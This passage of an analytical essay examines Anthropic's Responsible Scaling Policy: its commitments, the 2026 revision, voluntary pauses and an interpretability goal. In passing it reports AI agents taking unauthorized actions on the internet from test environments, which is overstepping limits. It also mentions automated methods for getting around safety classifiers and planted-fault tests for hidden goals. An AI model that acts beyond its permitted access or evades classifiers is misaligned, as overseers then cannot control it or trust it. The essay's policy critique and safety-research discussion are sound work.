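If that warning is right, good behaviour by current models is only weak evidence for an optimistic scenario. Suppose the models have a 90 percent chance of passing their safety tests in an optimistic scenario and an 80 percent chance in a pessimistic one. A checker who starts with even odds and sees them pass should raise the odds of the optimistic scenario only to 9 to 8, or about 53 percent. Anthropic's solution was to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had "sufficient evidence" that it wasn't, but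 it didn't define "sufficient".

Anthropic also argued that many serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need to work with the largest models. In the pessimistic scenario, they would be gathering evidence by building systems that nobody should build. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off, but a company that reasons this way especially needs a stopping point, because it can justify each new model as the next experiment.

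Anthropic doesn't seem to have said since then which scenario it thinks is true. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, came close in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that he believed people could build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This exit condition covers the whole company, but its trigger is a belief, like the Alignment Research Center's. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hadn't explained why he thought Anthropic could build AI safely or why he expected to notice if it couldn't.

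### If-then commitments

In the same 2023 document, Anthropic said it planned to commit to not developing models beyond a certain capability threshold unless it could meet safety standards. It made this commitment that September in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which became a model for other companies' safety frameworks.

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Each set of safeguards corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it expected to understand those risks better as it approached them.

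Under the policy, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

Anthropic hoped that the policy would lead its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that rival companies would copy the approach. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. It also hoped that governments would be helping by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone.

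In October 2024 Anthropic reported some small early lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, but the change relaxed a condition that Anthropic had slightly missed.

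### The ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. The deployment half of the standard is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers to check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

Anthropic had not established that its models were dangerous enough to need these safeguards. The models could pass most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

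Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but the decision also fits the rule in force at the time. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic could therefore act once it could no longer show that a model was safe, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Writing a condition this way is useful when the test is poor, because uncertainty then leads to more caution.

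On this reading, Anthropic honoured the condition. The required action was fairly undemanding, since Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. Anthropic never had to pause, because the safeguards were available when it needed them.

The security half of the standard is less clear-cut, because Anthropic narrowed it in the same month that it activated ASL-3. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or any state-compromised insider. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic recorded the change publicly and called it a minor revision. It may have been a sensible correction, since employees with privileged access are very hard to defend against.

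### Version 3.0 and the "significant lead"

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In its record of changes, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes the 2024 pledge as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That pledge didn't depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix specifies when Anthropic would delay its own work. Much of it concerns "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024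 rate, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
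| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor can't make a strong argument for safety | None in the appendix | No |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list but follows from the other three. In the first situation, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself therefore decides when the commitment ends, and it doesn't say how many months would count as a significant lead.

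Anthropic seems to be in a close race. In November 2026 Amodei said that leading American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic is unlikely to have the clear evidence of a lead that the first commitment requires, and the second commitment would require all its relevant competitors to be careful.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and its influence over the rest of the industry.

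Anthropic also gave reasons based on two and a half years of using the policy. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a model had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate in the United States favoured growth and competition. Some safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, whose highest security standard for AI models is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

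Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected that option because loose definitions would undermine the policy's purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for this choice, since outsiders can object to an open retreat more easily than to a weak definition.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

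### The case against the change

A critic can accept every fact in this account and still think that Anthropic gave up the most useful part of the policy. A promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to continue. Under version 3.0, the promise lapses in a close race unless all the relevant competitors are careful too. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could continue with inadequate safeguards as long as none had a significant lead.

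The warning that Karnofsky mentioned is only a partial defence. It covered a situation in which rivals didn't follow similar rules. Anthropic described a careful company pausing while others moved ahead, but said this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the pledge before such a situation arose because it thought one was likely.

Some staff may have joined Anthropic partly because of the pledge. Amodei has written that many people joined because of some responsible practice Anthropic was known for, and that he asks new staff to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He considers this one of the main ways Anthropic influences its rivals. If the pledge to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic got some of the benefit of a strict promise without having to keep it.

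Anthropic's argument about impossible safeguards is its best one, but it doesn't require such a broad change. Anthropic could have dropped the requirement for security that no company can achieve and kept an unconditional pledge for safeguards within its power. For example, it could have promised that, whatever its rivals did, it wouldn't train a highly capable model until it had a working system for monitoring how its staff and AI agents used that model. Version 3.0 includes monitoring among Anthropic's plans for this level, but outside the situations in the appendix, it doesn't promise to delay a model until the monitoring works.

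### Rewritten, but not broken

Anthropic changed its pledge before breaking it, which would have meant training or releasing a model that required safeguards Anthropic didn't have. It published the new text and explained its reasons, so employees, customers and lawmakers could respond before the old rule would have required a pause. If Anthropic had ignored the rule, they might have found out only after the danger had arrived, and they would have had less reason to believe the rest of the policy.

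Anthropic had also found that its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, so it would be odd to keep relying on them just to stay consistent.

The difference is smaller for someone who wants to predict what Anthropic will do. A condition that a company can revise whenever it starts to look burdensome will rarely make the company do anything it doesn't already want to do. The timing of a revision is therefore important evidence. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

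Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, but not necessarily to pause. As Anthropic said, it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. But it did so when those levels no longer looked remote, and after describing the pledge as firm for more than two years.

Version 3.0 adds some commitments that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public "rather than hard commitments". It also wrote that it would try not to weaken a goal simply because it couldn't achieve it.

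One goal, which Anthropic set in February, was to develop by 1 January 2027 an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026 after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal had a date and a fairly clear standard, but Anthropic judged the result itself and had attached no consequence to failure.

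### The pauses of 2026

In summer 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions on the internet from testing environments. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning. The rule it had rewritten did not prompt these decisions. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared the move with OpenAI's earlier pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

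No published rule seems to have required either step, but Anthropic had allowed for both. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, went a little further, saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments didn't cover. That sentence makes a pause more likely, but nobody could show that Anthropic had violated it.

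In September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, and has since begun working with evaluators. Mowshowitz called this an excellent commitment but argued that AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

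On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents".

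Anthropic took other expensive steps at the same time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

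| What Anthropic did | What it had published beforehand | Rule or discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Activated ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Required safeguards unless it could show that a model was far from the threshold | Rule |
| Published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Promised such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | Rule |
| Halted external cyber evaluations and some training, summer 2026 | A statement that it might pause in cases its policy didn't cover | Discretion |
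| Brought in embedded evaluators, autumn 2026 | Amodei's September commitment | Public pledge, with the extent of access in dispute |
| Postponed pretraining, November 2026 | No published standard found | Discretion |

In this record, Anthropic followed written rules when it added safeguards and published reports, but every decision to stop or delay work was discretionary. That counts partly in Anthropic's favour, because it delayed work even though its policy didn't promise a delay in a close race. Critics who expected version 3.0 to end voluntary pauses were therefore too pessimistic about 2026.

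Anthropic's next decision is still hard to predict if it rests on discretion. Amodei hasn't published the standard that the new model must meet, so in January outsiders will be able to see whether training has started but not whether Anthropic was ready. The company is also under different pressure now that it is publicly traded. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before he announced the delay, and its value soon fell from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. Executives would find it easier to delay a model against shareholders' wishes if they had already published a rule requiring it.

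Amodei would prefer a rule that binds everyone. His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of AI development. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0, because a company that pauses under such a law doesn't fall behind domestic rivals that must do the same. But he considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country and company, which would help show how much of Amodei's objection depends on competition.

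### Interpretability by 2027

In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, a date that is now close. This goal matters more to Anthropic than an ordinary milestone because in 2023 the company called interpretability its best bet if alignment turned out to be fairly hard.

The wording is ambiguous in several places. "By 2027" could mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. "Most" suggests more than half, but nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can calculate what share the tools have found. A "problem" might be anything from a tendency to flatter users to a hidden plan to sabotage research.

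A test with planted problems would reduce this uncertainty. Outside researchers could take 100 copies of a model, secretly train a different fault into each of 50, and leave the rest unaltered. Anthropic's team would then examine all the copies. To meet the goal, it might have to identify at least 40 of the faults while raising a false alarm on no more than five of the unaltered copies. The threshold of 40 is well above half, to reflect the word "reliably".

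A second team should attempt the same task without interpretability tools, by questioning the models and reading their written reasoning. If that team found 38 of the faults, interpretability would have added little. Google DeepMind's team gave its sparse autoencoders lower priority after a similar comparison.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so Anthropic could also list the serious problems discovered in its 2026 models, including the unauthorized actions that led to the summer pauses. It could then report how many of these its interpretability tools had flagged beforehand.

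The search for a deliberately trained goal and Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the tools can help with particular investigations, but not how often they would miss a problem nobody was looking for.

Anthropic's plans also give interpretability a smaller role than Amodei's goal does. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises that its alignment assessments for models that could greatly accelerate AI research will be "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" alongside other methods. It could keep that promise with tools that find only a minority of problems.

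Neither Amodei's goal nor the policy seems to specify what Anthropic would do if the tools fell short. By Anthropic's 2023 reasoning, a clear failure would be evidence that alignment is harder than the company hoped, and that it should move closer to its plan for the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic could commit to that now by naming a test score below which it would delay its next generation of models, and asking one of its embedded evaluators to run the test before the end of 2027.
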